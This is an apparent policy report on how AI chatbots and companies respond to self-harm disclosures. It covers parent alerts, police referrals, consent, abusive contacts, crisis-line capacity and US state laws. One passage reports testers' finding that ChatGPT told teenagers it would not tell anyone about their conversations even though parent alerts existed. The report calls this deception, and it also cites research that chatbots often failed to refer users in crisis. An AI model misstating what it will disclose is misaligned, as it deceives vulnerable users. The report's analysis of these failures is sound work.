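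In July 2026, Meta began alerting parents to teenagers' self-harm chats with AI. The alerts were available to parents who use Instagram's supervision tools in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, and Meta planned to offer them worldwide by the end of the year. A person reviews every conversation that Meta's detection system flags. Meta alerts the parent even if the teenager's intent is unclear, and accepts that some alerts will be unnecessary. The alert leaves out the exact message and includes advice on how to raise the subject (Constantin, 2026, *Meta will alert parents to teens’ self-harm chats with AI*).

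In early November 2026, Google's Gemini did not alert parents when their children discussed self-harm, but Schenck and AssembleDebug (2026) reported in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* that Google appeared to be building such an alert. Anthropic limits Claude to adults and disables accounts that seem to belong to minors (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide*, 2026).

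#### Whether the alerts arrive

The only detailed test is Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Its testers created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked each one to a parent's account, and played four invented teenagers who spoke openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and no parent account received an alert.

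The organisation also ran a larger set of prompts on two accounts over several weeks.

| | Before the August 2026 update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sent | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that psychiatrists had judged to need a crisis referral | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts received | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | 3 hours and 3 days after the first crisis-level message | Within an hour of testing on the topic |

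Headlines about two alerts in 450 prompts make the system look worse than the data justify, because all 450 prompts came from one account and no parent would want 251 alerts. One quick alert and a reminder if the danger continued would be reasonable. But the parent got no reminder, and neither of the later alerts gave the time of the conversation.

The lack of alerts on the new accounts is more worrying. OpenAI responded that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can start. It told Tech Times UK (*ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026) that it uses this time to confirm the parent's identity, so that it doesn't connect a teenager to the wrong adult or "a bad actor". That is a good reason for a delay, but Common Sense Media found that some of the accounts that produced no alerts had been linked for longer. It concluded that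 alerts depend on weeks of sensitive conversations and not on how serious a message is. This fits the results, but with only four alerts in total, it remains a guess about how the system works. The organisation also reports that AI mental health apps designed for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of similar disclosures, so faster alerts are possible.

The app should tell the parent if alerts aren't active yet. ChatGPT's replies also have to match what the product does. Tech Times UK reported that, according to Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, ChatGPT assured teenage testers it wouldn't tell anyone about their conversations. A teenager who believed this would have been deceived if their parent then received an alert.

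Teenagers can also avoid the alerts. Consumer Reports notes that parents are told if their child unlinks the account, but the child can open a new account with another email address or use ChatGPT without logging in. Parents who receive no alert therefore can't assume their child is safe.

#### When the parent is the danger

In one of Common Sense Media's tests, a fictional 14-year-old told ChatGPT that her abusive father would kill her if it contacted him. No alert arrived, but a more reliable system might have sent him one.

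Meta's policy of alerting parents when in doubt assumes that a needless alert does little harm. That assumption is reasonable for most families but dangerous for some. Before sending an alert, reviewers should therefore also check whether the teenager describes violence, threats or fear at home. If so, they should hold the alert, and the chatbot should ask about another adult and offer a children's helpline. A teenager can invent an abusive parent to stop an alert, but the company can still offer these other kinds of help and, if the child's life is in immediate danger, consider alerting the emergency services.

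### Which companies contact the emergency services

AI companies are readier to call the police about threats to other people than about a user's own suicide risk.

In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy, but might refer imminent threats of serious harm to others. Its April 2026 policy keeps the distinction. OpenAI notifies the police of an imminent and credible risk to others, even if the user hasn't stated a target, method and time. For self-harm, the policy describes ChatGPT telling users to seek emergency help. OpenAI also raised the possibility in 2025 of notifying authorities about minors, but ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* found the details unclear.

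In July 2026 Meta said it was building a way to contact emergency services when a conversation with Meta AI suggests that an adult or teenager is at imminent risk of suicide. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram.

Anthropic's privacy policy allows the company to share personal data with the police when it believes in good faith that this is needed to "prevent serious harm to any person", which could include the user or someone else. The known cases involve threats to others. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Florida woman who allegedly told Claude in September 2026 that she would shoot up a sheriff's office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages, its reviewers reported them, and deputies arrested her at home.

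Smaller companies that employ clinicians may go further, as Sona's did when they asked a county crisis service for a welfare check.

There is a case for treating threats to others differently from suicide risk. The target of a threat hasn't agreed to any risk and may not know about it, while a suicidal user might still accept help and could be frightened off by the police. If a user threatens both themselves and others, such as a man who says he will kill his wife and then himself, the policy should apply the rule for threats to others.

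### What a dispatcher needs

A dispatcher can't send help in response to an alert such as "a user in Ohio may be suicidal", so a company requesting help has to provide a more specific location.

| What the dispatcher needs | What the company may have | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A location | An IP address, a billing address or an address the user typed | The user has a VPN, has moved or is travelling |
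| An identity | A name, email address or phone number | The user gave a nickname, shares the account or isn't logged in |
| A reason to go now | The user's words and when they wrote them | The messages are hours old, or the user was writing fiction |
| Someone to answer questions | A reviewer who has read the conversation | Nobody is on duty, or the reviewer doesn't speak the language |

An IP address often gives only a rough area. Getting a street address from it usually requires asking the internet provider, which generally means involving the police. When OpenAI described its policy in 2025, heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* asked whether the company would alert the police where the user was or where OpenAI was, and doubted that it could alert the user's local police unless the user had shared their location.

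A case from late 2026 shows that an AI company can alert the police to a user in another country, but that the process can be slow. On the afternoon of 24 November, a man in his forties in Namyangju, South Korea, was annoyed by one of Claude's answers and told it that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters. According to *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* (Kim, 2026), Anthropic immediately passed the message and his details to the FBI, which contacted the Korean police. The police identified him by his IP address and arrived at his flat eight days later, on 2 December, with a special unit standing by. They found no explosives, and he said he had been angry and joking. *韩国男子与Claude聊天扬言炸Anthropic公司，惊动FBI* (Global Times, 2026) adds that the police judged there was no real danger and did not open a formal case.

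The visit took eight days to arrange, and even one day would be too long for a person who intends to die tonight. The reports don't explain why it took that long. The police might move faster for someone whose life is in danger, but this case involved a bomb threat against a well-known company, which was presumably not a low priority.

Calling directly would be quicker, but emergency numbers connect to a dispatcher near the caller. An employee in San Francisco who dials 911 about a user in Seoul reaches a San Francisco dispatcher. The company needs full-length numbers that work from abroad, staff who can explain the situation in the right language, and a dispatcher who believes them. It also has to comply with data-protection law in both countries. If the location is wrong, officers may go to an empty flat while the company believes help has arrived. This could happen with Lucía, whose account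 pointed to Madrid while she was travelling.

A company could instead arrange in advance for a crisis line in each of its main markets to take such cases, because crisis lines already deal with local dispatchers. The chatbot can also ask, "Where are you right now? I'd like someone to be able to reach you." A recent answer is more reliable than anything the company can infer, though it can still be false. Slashdot raised the danger of swatting, in which someone poses as another person and makes violent threats so that armed police raid the victim's home. A hoaxer could just as easily pretend to be suicidal. Reviewers should therefore compare a typed address with the account's other details and tell the dispatcher what they couldn't confirm.

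### Whether sending help does good

Meta made more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services worldwide in one year for suicide risk on Facebook and Instagram. This is the largest record of such alerts by a technology company, and it shows that a company can make them at scale. Meta's announcement does not include how many of the people referred were in danger, were found in time or were taken to hospital against their will, or whether anyone was harmed during a responder's visit. A company that makes this many referrals should be able to follow up on at least a sample with the responders and publish the results.

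Facebook's record may also be a poor guide to chatbots. People usually write posts for others to see, so someone who posts about suicide has already told somebody. A chatbot user may have chosen the chatbot because it was private. Chatbots could lead to more requests for welfare checks, too. Each week, an estimated 1.35 million people have conversations with OpenAI's chatbot that show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If OpenAI requested a welfare check on one in every thousand of them, it would make about 70,000 requests a year, nearly four times Meta's total.

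There is little evidence on the visits themselves. Sona's single welfare check ended without a hospital stay, but nobody knows what would have happened without the visit. Tucson's mobile crisis teams have a more encouraging record, which is a reason to ask for a mobile crisis team before the police wherever one can arrive in time. No study appears to have compared people who received an involuntary welfare check with similar people who did not, and assigning the checks at random would be very hard to justify.

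The harms are also hard to count, because people who stay silent don't appear in any record. Some people already avoid seeking help because they fear forced hospitalisation or the police, and publicity about threats may add to that fear. The woman arrested in Florida later said she used AI like a "diary", and the sheriff told the public that "you are never truly anonymous". Someone with suicidal thoughts could easily conclude that this applies to them too.

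### The argument over consent

People who want companies to act without consent can point to the case of Sophie Rottenberg. If someone tells only a chatbot how much danger they are in, respecting their privacy may mean that nobody who could help finds out. An acute wish to die often passes, so an unwanted intervention may protect what that person will want next week. Crisis counsellors already send help without consent as a last resort, and it seems odd for a company with the same information to do nothing because its product isn't a person.

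Slashdot notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for conversations with ChatGPT to have the kind of privacy given to those with a therapist, lawyer or doctor. But therapists and doctors can usually break confidentiality when a life is in immediate danger, so the comparison supports strong privacy with an exception for such emergencies.

The practical arguments for requiring consent are stronger. A counsellor who sends an ambulance has already talked to the person, asked about their plans and tried gentler options, while a reviewer has only a transcript. Partnership on AI also cautions that any assessment is poor at predicting suicides. If a reviewer mistakes song lyrics for a suicide plan, armed officers can end up at the user's home. And if users learn that disclosing suicidal thoughts can lead to a police visit, they may stop disclosing them, and the chatbot can then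 no longer refer them to anyone.

Whether sending help does more good than harm therefore depends heavily on how many people would keep quiet to avoid it. Suppose 1,000 people tell a chatbot they want to die and ten of them are about to act. Sending help can benefit those ten at most. If fear of the police makes a fifth of the 1,000 keep quiet, two of the ten lose that chance, and 198 other people lose whatever good the conversation and the referral would have done them. The policy might still be worthwhile if it saved several of the other eight, but it would do only harm if it saved none of them. Nobody seems to have measured how many chatbot users would keep quiet or how many would be saved.

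Consent in advance avoids part of the problem. Ruth can decide on a calm afternoon who should hear if she is in danger, and whether the company may give her address to a crisis team. A deployer should offer this choice to everyone and honour it. For users who have made no choice, a defensible policy is to send help without consent only when all of these are true:

- The user describes an attempt under way, or has a plan, the means and the intention to act now.
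- A trained person has read the conversation and agrees.
- The chatbot has urged the user to call the emergency number, and staff have tried to reach them if they can do so without losing time.
- The company has a location it has good reason to trust.

The product should explain this rule at sign-up, and the chatbot should describe it accurately when asked. Some people will disclose less as a result, but a secret rule would lose users' trust as soon as the first case became public.

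### When the chosen contact is an abusive partner

Suppose Dana added her partner, Mark, as her trusted contact a year ago, either because he seemed kind then or because he stood beside her and told her to. He has since become violent. One night she tells ChatGPT that he has hit her again, that he checks her phone, and that she wants to die.

The system flags the conversation and ChatGPT tells her that it may notify Mark. If she does nothing and the reviewers agree that the danger is serious, he will get a message saying that she has been discussing suicide. He won't see what she wrote, but he will know that she has been confiding in ChatGPT. He could demand to read the conversation, punish her for it, or later use the alert to argue that she is unfit to look after their children.

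She could remove him, but OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* says that a removed contact receives a notification. Mark may well see it as a sign that she is planning to leave. OpenAI tells people who have been removed that there can be various reasons, such as not meeting the age requirement, but Mark knows he is old enough, so this does little to hide her decision. She also can't add her sister without Mark finding out, because an account can have only one contact. She would have to remove him first, and her sister would then have to accept.

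The removal notice presumably exists so that a contact doesn't go on believing they will hear if something is wrong. That is a fair reason in most friendships, but it puts Dana at risk. A safer version of the feature would make five changes:

1. **Let her pause or remove a contact without telling them.** The product could offer to send a notice and leave the decision to her.
2. **Ask before every alert.** "Is Mark safe to tell tonight?" takes one tap to answer. If she says no, he gets nothing.
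3. **Have reviewers check the contact as well as the danger.** They are already reading the conversation, and OpenAI describes their task only as judging whether there is a serious safety concern. Violence, threats or fear of the contact should block the alert even if Dana hasn't answered the question. A complaint that he never listens should not.
4. **Allow a second contact**, so that blocking Mark doesn't leave her with nobody.
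5. **Keep the warning off the lock screen.** A notification that mentions suicide or Mark's name could reach him before any alert does.

The chatbot should also refer Dana to a domestic abuse service, in addition to the crisis line, and ask whether she can safely call or text from this phone. If Mark is in the next room, a text may be safer than a call, and she may want to delete it afterwards.

Blocking the alert to Mark shouldn't automatically lead to a police visit. Officers might protect Dana, or they might talk to Mark, accept his account and leave her alone with him. If her life is in immediate danger, the chatbot should urge her to call the emergency number. If the company requests help itself, the reviewer must tell the dispatcher about the violence so that responders speak to Dana alone.

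## Whether crisis lines can take the extra demand

A referral helps only if someone answers. In the United States, the 988 crisis line answers about nine in ten calls, on average within 40 seconds. Its text and chat services are less dependable, and many chatbot users would rather type than talk. The extra demand from chatbots is very uncertain, with plausible estimates differing by a factor of more than 25.

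### How busy 988 is

The most complete figures come from *Suicide Prevention* (2026), an audit by GAO, the US Congress's watchdog agency. They cover July 2022, when 988 launched, to September 2025.

| | Calls | Texts | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts in September 2025 | 460,264 | 119,747 | 92,936 |
| Growth since July 2022 | 87% | 260% | 23% |
| Share answered | Rose from 83% to 90% | 82% to 100%, depending on the month | 70% to 99%, depending on the month |
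| Average wait, best and worst months | 31 and 39 seconds | 44 seconds and over 12 minutes | 27 seconds and over 4 minutes |
| Average conversation | 14 minutes | 53 minutes | 30 minutes |

In March 2026, the 988 crisis line received 15% more contacts than a year earlier and nearly 50% more than two years earlier, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026).

About 46,000 calls to 988 in September 2025 ended before a counsellor picked up, some because the caller had changed their mind or lost their connection. KFF's *Demand for 988 Continues to Grow at Third Anniversary* puts disconnected contacts at 9% in 2025, down from 30% just before 988's launch.

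Official wait times exclude the greeting and menu because, according to SAMHSA's *988 Lifeline Performance Metrics*, timing starts only once the person has chosen a service. If no local counsellor answers, a call moves to a national backup centre after about two minutes, and a text or chat after five. In the backup centres' worst months, texters waited more than 21 minutes on average and the centres answered only 57% of chats.

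Answer rates also vary widely between states. In September 2025, the share of calls answered ranged from 57% in one state to 100% in another. Local centres in some states answered about 6% of texts and chats, and nearly all the rest went to the backups.

Spanish speakers have no backup, because the backup centres work only in English. The Spanish service answered 84% of calls and 76% of chats in September 2025. It has never answered fewer than 97% of texts in a month, although the average wait once exceeded ten minutes. So a product with Spanish-speaking users in the US should probably offer texting first and warn them that a reply may take a while.

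Helping someone by text also takes the most counsellor time. Texts made up 18% of contacts in September 2025, but they would have taken 41% of the conversation time if every contact had become a conversation of average length for its type. Some counsellors handle two or more text conversations at once, which reduces the time needed per conversation. Putting the text option first suits people who won't phone, but it sends them to the 988 service with the least spare capacity.

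These figures don't apply to crisis lines elsewhere. India's TeleMANAS has taken more than 3.4 million calls since 2022, according to South First (2026), so it too works on a national scale. Many services are much smaller. eWeek's *ChatGPT as a First Step in Reporting Organised and Ritual Abuse* cites a Guardian figure of 36,700 calls in nine years, or about 80 a week, for Britain's National Association for People Abused in Childhood (NAPAC). A deployer with users in the UK or Australia should ask Samaritans or Lifeline Australia for answer rates and waiting times by phone, text and chat before deciding which channel to show first.

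### Staff and money

Matthews, Brooks Holliday and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers*, surveyed the leaders of 988's centres in mid-2025 and heard from 159 of 206. Of the centres that gave an ideal staffing level, 71% were below it. A typical shift had nine counsellors on average, though a few very large centres raised that figure. Half of the centres handled no texts or chats. Most also answered other hotlines, so a surge on 988 takes counsellors away from those lines.

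In the same survey, 89% of centre leaders reported some difficulty finding the money to hire, but only 20% found it very difficult. The Washington Times (2026) overstated this result when it reported that 89% of centres "lacked the funds to hire". Only 9% of leaders found it very difficult to maintain enough staff for the contacts they receive. The network is under strain, but most of its managers don't describe it as close to failing. Nextgov's *National crisis and support hotline operations remained consistent despite staffing cuts* (2026) reports that 988's answer rates for calls and texts held steady through fiscal 2025.

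The federal government and the states fund crisis lines, and much of the money is temporary. In May 2026 SAMHSA awarded the non-profit Vibrant Emotional Health $255 million to run the 988 network for five more years, according to Open Minds' *SAMHSA Awards $255 Million To Vibrant Emotional Health*. The previous five-year agreement had reached $635.7 million by July 2025, but the two totals may not cover the same work. Twelve states charge phone customers a 988 fee of 12 to 72 cents, and five more regularly set aside money. Officials in one state told GAO that without federal funds they would cut their centre's hours and phase out texts and chats, the services that chatbot users are most likely to want.

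#### The closure of the LGBTQ+ option

In September 2022, 988 began offering LGBTQ+ young people a separate group of specially trained counsellors. The group took 1,752 contacts in its first month and 69,571 in June 2025, about 8% of all 988 contacts. According to Good Morning America, a Trevor Project spokesperson told ABC News that federal money had allowed the Trevor Project and other organisations to double their capacity. When the government closed the option in July 2025, SAMHSA said the funding had run out.

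Congress then restored the money and pressed the government to reopen 988's LGBTQ service (KFF, *As HHS Restores the LGBTQ 988 Suicide and Crisis Line*, 2026). The service was operating again by 1 October 2026 (Gebbia, *AFSP Statement by Bob Gebbia, CEO, on Restoration of Specialized 988 Support*, 2026). Use rebounded quickly (KFF, *988’s LGBTQ Service Rebounds After a Year-Long Trump Administration Shut Down*, 2026), which suggests that the need had not gone away.

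Deployers who removed the option from their prompts in 2025 should now put it back. The episode also shows how fast capacity can disappear when it depends on one funder, and the risk is the same if that funder is an AI company.

### Estimating the load from chatbots

OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026. If 0.15% of them still have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and everyone in that group gets a referral, 1.8 million people would be referred each week.

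The number of people who contact a service depends almost entirely on the uptake rate. At 0.6%, the share of showings of a Google advert that led to a call in the American campaign, about 11,000 people a week would do so. At 16%, the cautious figure for Koko users who saw an ordinary list of crisis services, about 290,000 would, though neither rate comes from a general-purpose chatbot.

Both totals are worldwide, so most of these people would not contact 988. If 15% were in the United States, a share chosen only for illustration, 988 would get between 1,600 and 43,000 contacts a week. That is between 1% and more than a quarter of the roughly 157,000 contacts it handled per week in September 2025.

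The top of that range looks too high. Chatbots were already giving out crisis numbers in 2025, so 988's figures already include the people they refer. Yet total contacts grew by only 11.5% between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026). Chatbots could still account for a quarter of contacts if most of the people they refer were already calling by early 2025, or would have called anyway, but those people would add little extra demand.

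Nobody knows how many referred users would have called anyway. According to *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?* (Wise, 2026), fewer than one in five people in crisis use 988. That is close to the 16% from the Koko trial. Everyone in that trial saw a list of services, so it can't show how many would have found one by themselves. Subtracting one figure from the other wouldn't give the answer either, because Koko asked only about the hours after a referral.

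Fewer than 1.8 million people may see a referral, because Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reports on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users. The number could also be higher, because the estimate covers only one company's chatbot and leaves out people who get a referral without showing explicit signs of planning or intent.

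The average conversation lengths from GAO turn these contacts into hours of counsellors' time.

| If everyone used | 11,000 contacts a week worldwide | 290,000 a week worldwide | 1,600 a week to 988 | 43,000 a week to 988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls (14 minutes) | 2,600 hours | 68,000 hours | 370 hours | 10,000 hours |
| Chats (30 minutes) | 5,500 hours | 145,000 hours | 800 hours | 21,500 hours |
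| Texts (53 minutes) | 9,700 hours | 256,000 hours | 1,400 hours | 38,000 hours |

A full-time counsellor might spend 25 hours a week in conversation and the rest on notes, breaks, training and waiting for the next contact. On that assumption, 988 would need about 15 more counsellors if 1,600 people called, and about 1,500 more if 43,000 people texted. The centres in the 2025 survey had around 5,400 counsellors between them. The network could meet the lower demand without much trouble, but meeting the higher demand would take years of hiring.

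### How waits grow

A crisis line gets slow before it runs out of staff, because people don't call at even intervals. Let *n* be the number of counsellors on duty, *T* the average length of a conversation, *ρ* the share of counsellors' time that conversations take up, and *C* the chance that everyone is busy when a new person calls. The standard formula for the average wait is:

*C* × *T* / (*n* × (1 − *ρ*))

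As *ρ* approaches 1, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the wait rises sharply. Here is the result for nine counsellors taking 14-minute calls.

| Share of counsellors' time in use | Calls an hour | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 27 | 1.3 minutes |
| 80% | 31 | 3.4 minutes |
| 90% | 35 | 11 minutes |
| 95% | 37 | 26 minutes |

An increase from 35 to 37 calls an hour more than doubles the wait, but an extra 6% on a quiet afternoon would hardly matter. Average weekly load is therefore a poor guide to whether a line will cope. A chatbot that sends people mostly at one in the morning could cause trouble even if the weekly total is small.

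The formula assumes that nobody hangs up and that no call moves elsewhere. On 988, impatient callers hang up and unanswered calls go to the backups, so some of the strain shows up as abandoned and rerouted contacts. Sharing calls among more counsellors shortens waits. With 90 counsellors in one pool, each as busy as the nine in the 90% row, the average wait would fall from 11 minutes to under half a minute.

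As texts and chats to 988 rose sharply in June and July 2024, answer rates fell and waits grew. SAMHSA officials attributed the surge mainly to outside advertising campaigns and improvements to the service. A chatbot company that makes its referral more prominent for millions of people overnight is in effect running an advertising campaign. It should warn crisis lines several weeks ahead and introduce the change in stages. 988's administrator already forecasts call volume to help centres plan their shifts, so it could take the notice into account.

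### What crisis lines are seeing

Several helplines report that people now call after talking to a chatbot. Counsellors at TeleMANAS hear this more and more often, and one in Hyderabad described a caller who had spent hours with ChatGPT before dialling. NAPAC's chief executive, Gabrielle Shaw, said that over the previous six to twelve months some callers had explicitly said ChatGPT told them to seek help. The charity has also had a sustained rise in reports of ritual abuse, but we can't tell from some callers' statements how much of that rise comes from chatbots.

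NAPAC's entire volume, about 80 calls a week, is less than 1% of the lower estimate for ChatGPT. If a few popular chatbots began to recommend the same small specialist charity, they could double its workload without anyone at the AI companies noticing.

Chatbots also change helpline conversations. Child Helpline International (2026) says that many children now ask whether they are talking to a real person. It advises counsellors to answer honestly and, where appropriate, to ask, "Have you talked to an AI about this?" If so, they should record the platform, roughly what the chatbot said and whether it did any harm. Asking and recording this takes time in a conversation that may already be long, but it would produce information that is badly lacking.

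These reports are impressions. There seem to be no published figures on how many people chatbots send to crisis lines, or how many of those people needed something else, such as an ambulance or a service in another country.

No one has separated the effect of chatbots on total demand from other influences. Advertising, natural disasters, widely reported suicides and the time of year can all raise the number of contacts. KSL's *Utah 988 lifeline sees summer increase in calls* describes a summer rise during which the state's centre says it kept answering 90% of calls. Chatbots might also reduce demand. Samaritans (2026) notes that people increasingly use them for emotional support and can reach them instantly, and some of those people might otherwise have called a crisis line. 988's volume is still growing, so any such reduction is too small to reverse the trend, but it could be slowing the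 growth.

Crisis lines could track how often chatbots refer people to them by asking an optional question near the end of each conversation, "How did you hear about us?", and including a chatbot among the answers. Asking a sample of people for one week every few months would be enough to follow the trend and would take little time.

### Ways to ease the load

#### Referring by level of need

A chatbot that shows a crisis line to everyone its classifier flags will refer many people who are not suicidal. In the earlier example, about four in five flagged users were false alarms. If all flagged users were equally likely to contact the line, about four in five of the resulting conversations would also be with people who are not suicidal.

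Some users referred to crisis lines would do better elsewhere. A user who is in despair about an eviction might get more from 211, an American information line for food, housing and health care, and one who feels low most weeks may need a doctor. But 988 accepts anyone in emotional distress, including these users. A chatbot that tells users the line is only for emergencies, to save counsellors' time, could put off people in real danger who already doubt that their problem is serious enough.

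The chatbot should also suggest other services to people with less urgent needs, but never withhold the crisis line from someone who mentions wanting to die. This approach probably saves less counsellor time than a strict filter would, but its mistakes are much less dangerous.

#### Spreading contacts across services

The United States has crisis services beyond the 988 network. NRI's *Profiles Report* (2026) counted 573 behavioural health crisis contact centres, which answered more than 7.9 million contacts in 2024. These centres overlap with 988's, so spare capacity is hard to judge. Outside the US, OpenAI and other companies already use ThroughLine to spread users across local services.

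Spreading people evenly across crisis lines is a bad idea, because the wait depends on the size of the pool of counsellors. As demand rises, a small line with nine counsellors will have a queue long before a big one with 90. The product should send people where there is room, so it needs to know the current wait. 988's administrator already gives states and centres nearly live figures on waits and answer rates. An AI company could ask it for a much simpler signal that shows whether the current wait is short or long for each of phone, text and chat.

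Ruth's chatbot could then say, "Texting may take about fifteen minutes tonight. Calling is usually much quicker. Which would you prefer?" If she says she could never make a phone call, a fifteen-minute wait is still better than no help, and because she knows to expect it, she won't conclude after five minutes that nobody wants to talk to her. Without live figures, the chatbot can still tell her that text replies sometimes take a while.

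#### Payments from AI companies

Google's charitable arm, Google.org, pledged $30 million over three years to help hotlines around the world expand. The Becker's Behavioral Health article *Google builds crisis support tools into Gemini AI* dates the pledge to 7 April 2026. Jones Bell and Richardson add that Google will give $4 million to ReflexAI, which makes training tools for counsellors, and build Gemini into those tools.

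If an hour of a counsellor's time costs $40, including supervision and equipment, Google's $10 million a year would buy 250,000 hours, or about 4,800 a week. That would cover all of the lower worldwide estimate for ChatGPT if everyone called, or half of it if everyone texted, but only 2% to 7% of the higher estimate. The pledge would therefore meet much of the demand if few people act on referrals, but very little if many do. The amount is also fixed, so it won't grow if Gemini refers more people.

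A fee for each contact would grow with the crisis line's workload. At the same hourly cost, a call would come to about $9 and a text conversation to about $35. But a company could then save money by making its referral harder to find. It would also have a reason to dispute which callers it had sent, and the crisis line would have to track them. A yearly payment based on the number of users in each country would avoid both problems, because the company would have no reason to hide the referral and nobody would have to ask callers which app they came from.

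Whoever funds them, crisis lines need several years' notice before the money stops, because they can't hire and train counsellors on a grant that may end suddenly. An independent fund that takes money from several companies would be safer than one sponsor. A crisis line that depends on an AI company may hesitate to criticise that company's chatbot, and a shared fund would reduce that risk but not remove it.

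#### Automated triage

Crisis lines can also use software to decide whom to answer first. The Social Science Research Council describes tools that scan for keywords or phrases. These suit texts and chats because people often write something before a counsellor joins. 988, for instance, asks chat users about suicidal thoughts in a survey at the start.

Triage changes the order of the queue without adding counsellors, but it can greatly shorten the wait for urgent people. In the example of nine counsellors who are busy 90% of the time, everyone waits 11 minutes on average. If the software correctly marked one person in ten as urgent, those people would wait about 1 minute and everyone else about 12. If it marked half of the queue as urgent, those people would wait about 2 minutes and the rest about 19. A cautious tool that marks too many people as urgent therefore harms the others by making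 them wait much longer.

The bigger danger of ranking a queue by keywords is missing people who need help urgently. Keywords catch explicit statements more easily than hints, so someone who writes "I'm just so tired" may be placed behind people who used the expected words. A crisis line can reduce this risk by moving anyone who reaches a maximum wait to the front, and by having a person review the queue when it grows.

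Software can also help train counsellors. Google's *Meeting global mental health needs, with technology's help* describes a simulator that Google.org staff built with the Trevor Project. The Trevor Project used it to train thousands of counsellors with less work for its trainers. Training more counsellors addresses the shortage more directly than triage does, provided the line can afford to employ them.

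## What the law requires of a crisis referral

By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws that require companion chatbots to detect users who express suicidal thoughts and refer them to crisis services, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force by then, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The laws place the duty on the "operator", which roughly means the deployer. An operator can comply with the laws in California, New York, Oregon and Washington even if no user reaches a counsellor.

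### California's two laws

SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to anyone who offers a companion chatbot to users in California. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, video game characters that can't discuss mental health, and simple voice assistants.

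The definition may not cover ChatGPT or Gemini. An analysis for the California Legislature contrasted these "general-use models" with products marketed as companions. But the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not how it is marketed, so *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) predicts that it will cover some general-purpose chatbots. A company whose chatbot remembers its users and discusses their feelings should assume it has to comply.

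SB 243 gives operators five duties that bear on a referral:

- **Have a protocol** for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. Without one, the operator must not let the chatbot engage with users.
- **Refer users** who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line.
- **Publish details of the protocol** on its website.
- **Report every year**, from 1 July 2027, to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report gives the number of referrals in the previous calendar year and describes the protocols, without any personal information. The office then publishes the data.
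- **Use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation".**

The last duty is hard to interpret. The law names no method of measurement, and it states the duty in the section on annual reports, which don't have to include any such measurement. An operator would be wise to test its detection system against clinicians' judgements and keep the results. The referral duty is vague too. The law doesn't define what counts as expressing suicidal thoughts, so it is unclear whether hints are enough, and it doesn't require the crisis service to be open or to offer help in the user's language.

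#### Stricter rules for children

In September 2026 California passed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which covers users under 18. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties start on 1 July. Operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. An operator that keeps children out avoids the crisis duties in Adam's Law but must still follow SB 243.

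Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that operators would have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The full text, which the legislative database GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 1119* (2026), gives them a choice. If the operator decides there is a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of the following:

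- notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless this could put the child at risk of serious harm, and tell the child about it;
- give the child a quick way to connect directly to 988 or an equivalent crisis line, which can be through the child's own device.

A button that dials 988 seems to satisfy the second option, so even this law accepts a cold handoff.

The exception for dangerous parents is sensible, but a later clause omits it. That clause requires an operator to notify a parent "if practicable" when it knows of a child's serious self-harm linked to conversations with the chatbot. The danger from a violent parent may be just as great after a child has self-harmed.

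Other parts of Adam's Law could interfere with a referral. By default, operators must limit children to one hour per session and two hours per day, with no exception for a crisis. An operator should therefore keep the crisis line on screen after the time runs out. Operators must also turn off memory between conversations by default, but the law exempts information needed for the child's safety, so short notes about earlier warning signs, like those ChatGPT keeps, appear to be allowed.

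### New York and the other states

New York's AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). The text in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) requires "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and a referral to 988, a crisis text line or another appropriate service. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 per day of violation, and the money goes to a suicide prevention fund.

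New York's definition is narrower than California's. It covers only systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. It also exempts products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. A general-purpose chatbot could therefore fall under California's law but not New York's.

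A second New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans a dozen "unsafe" companion features for under-18s, according to Levy (2026) in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. One banned feature is encouraging self-harm, LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

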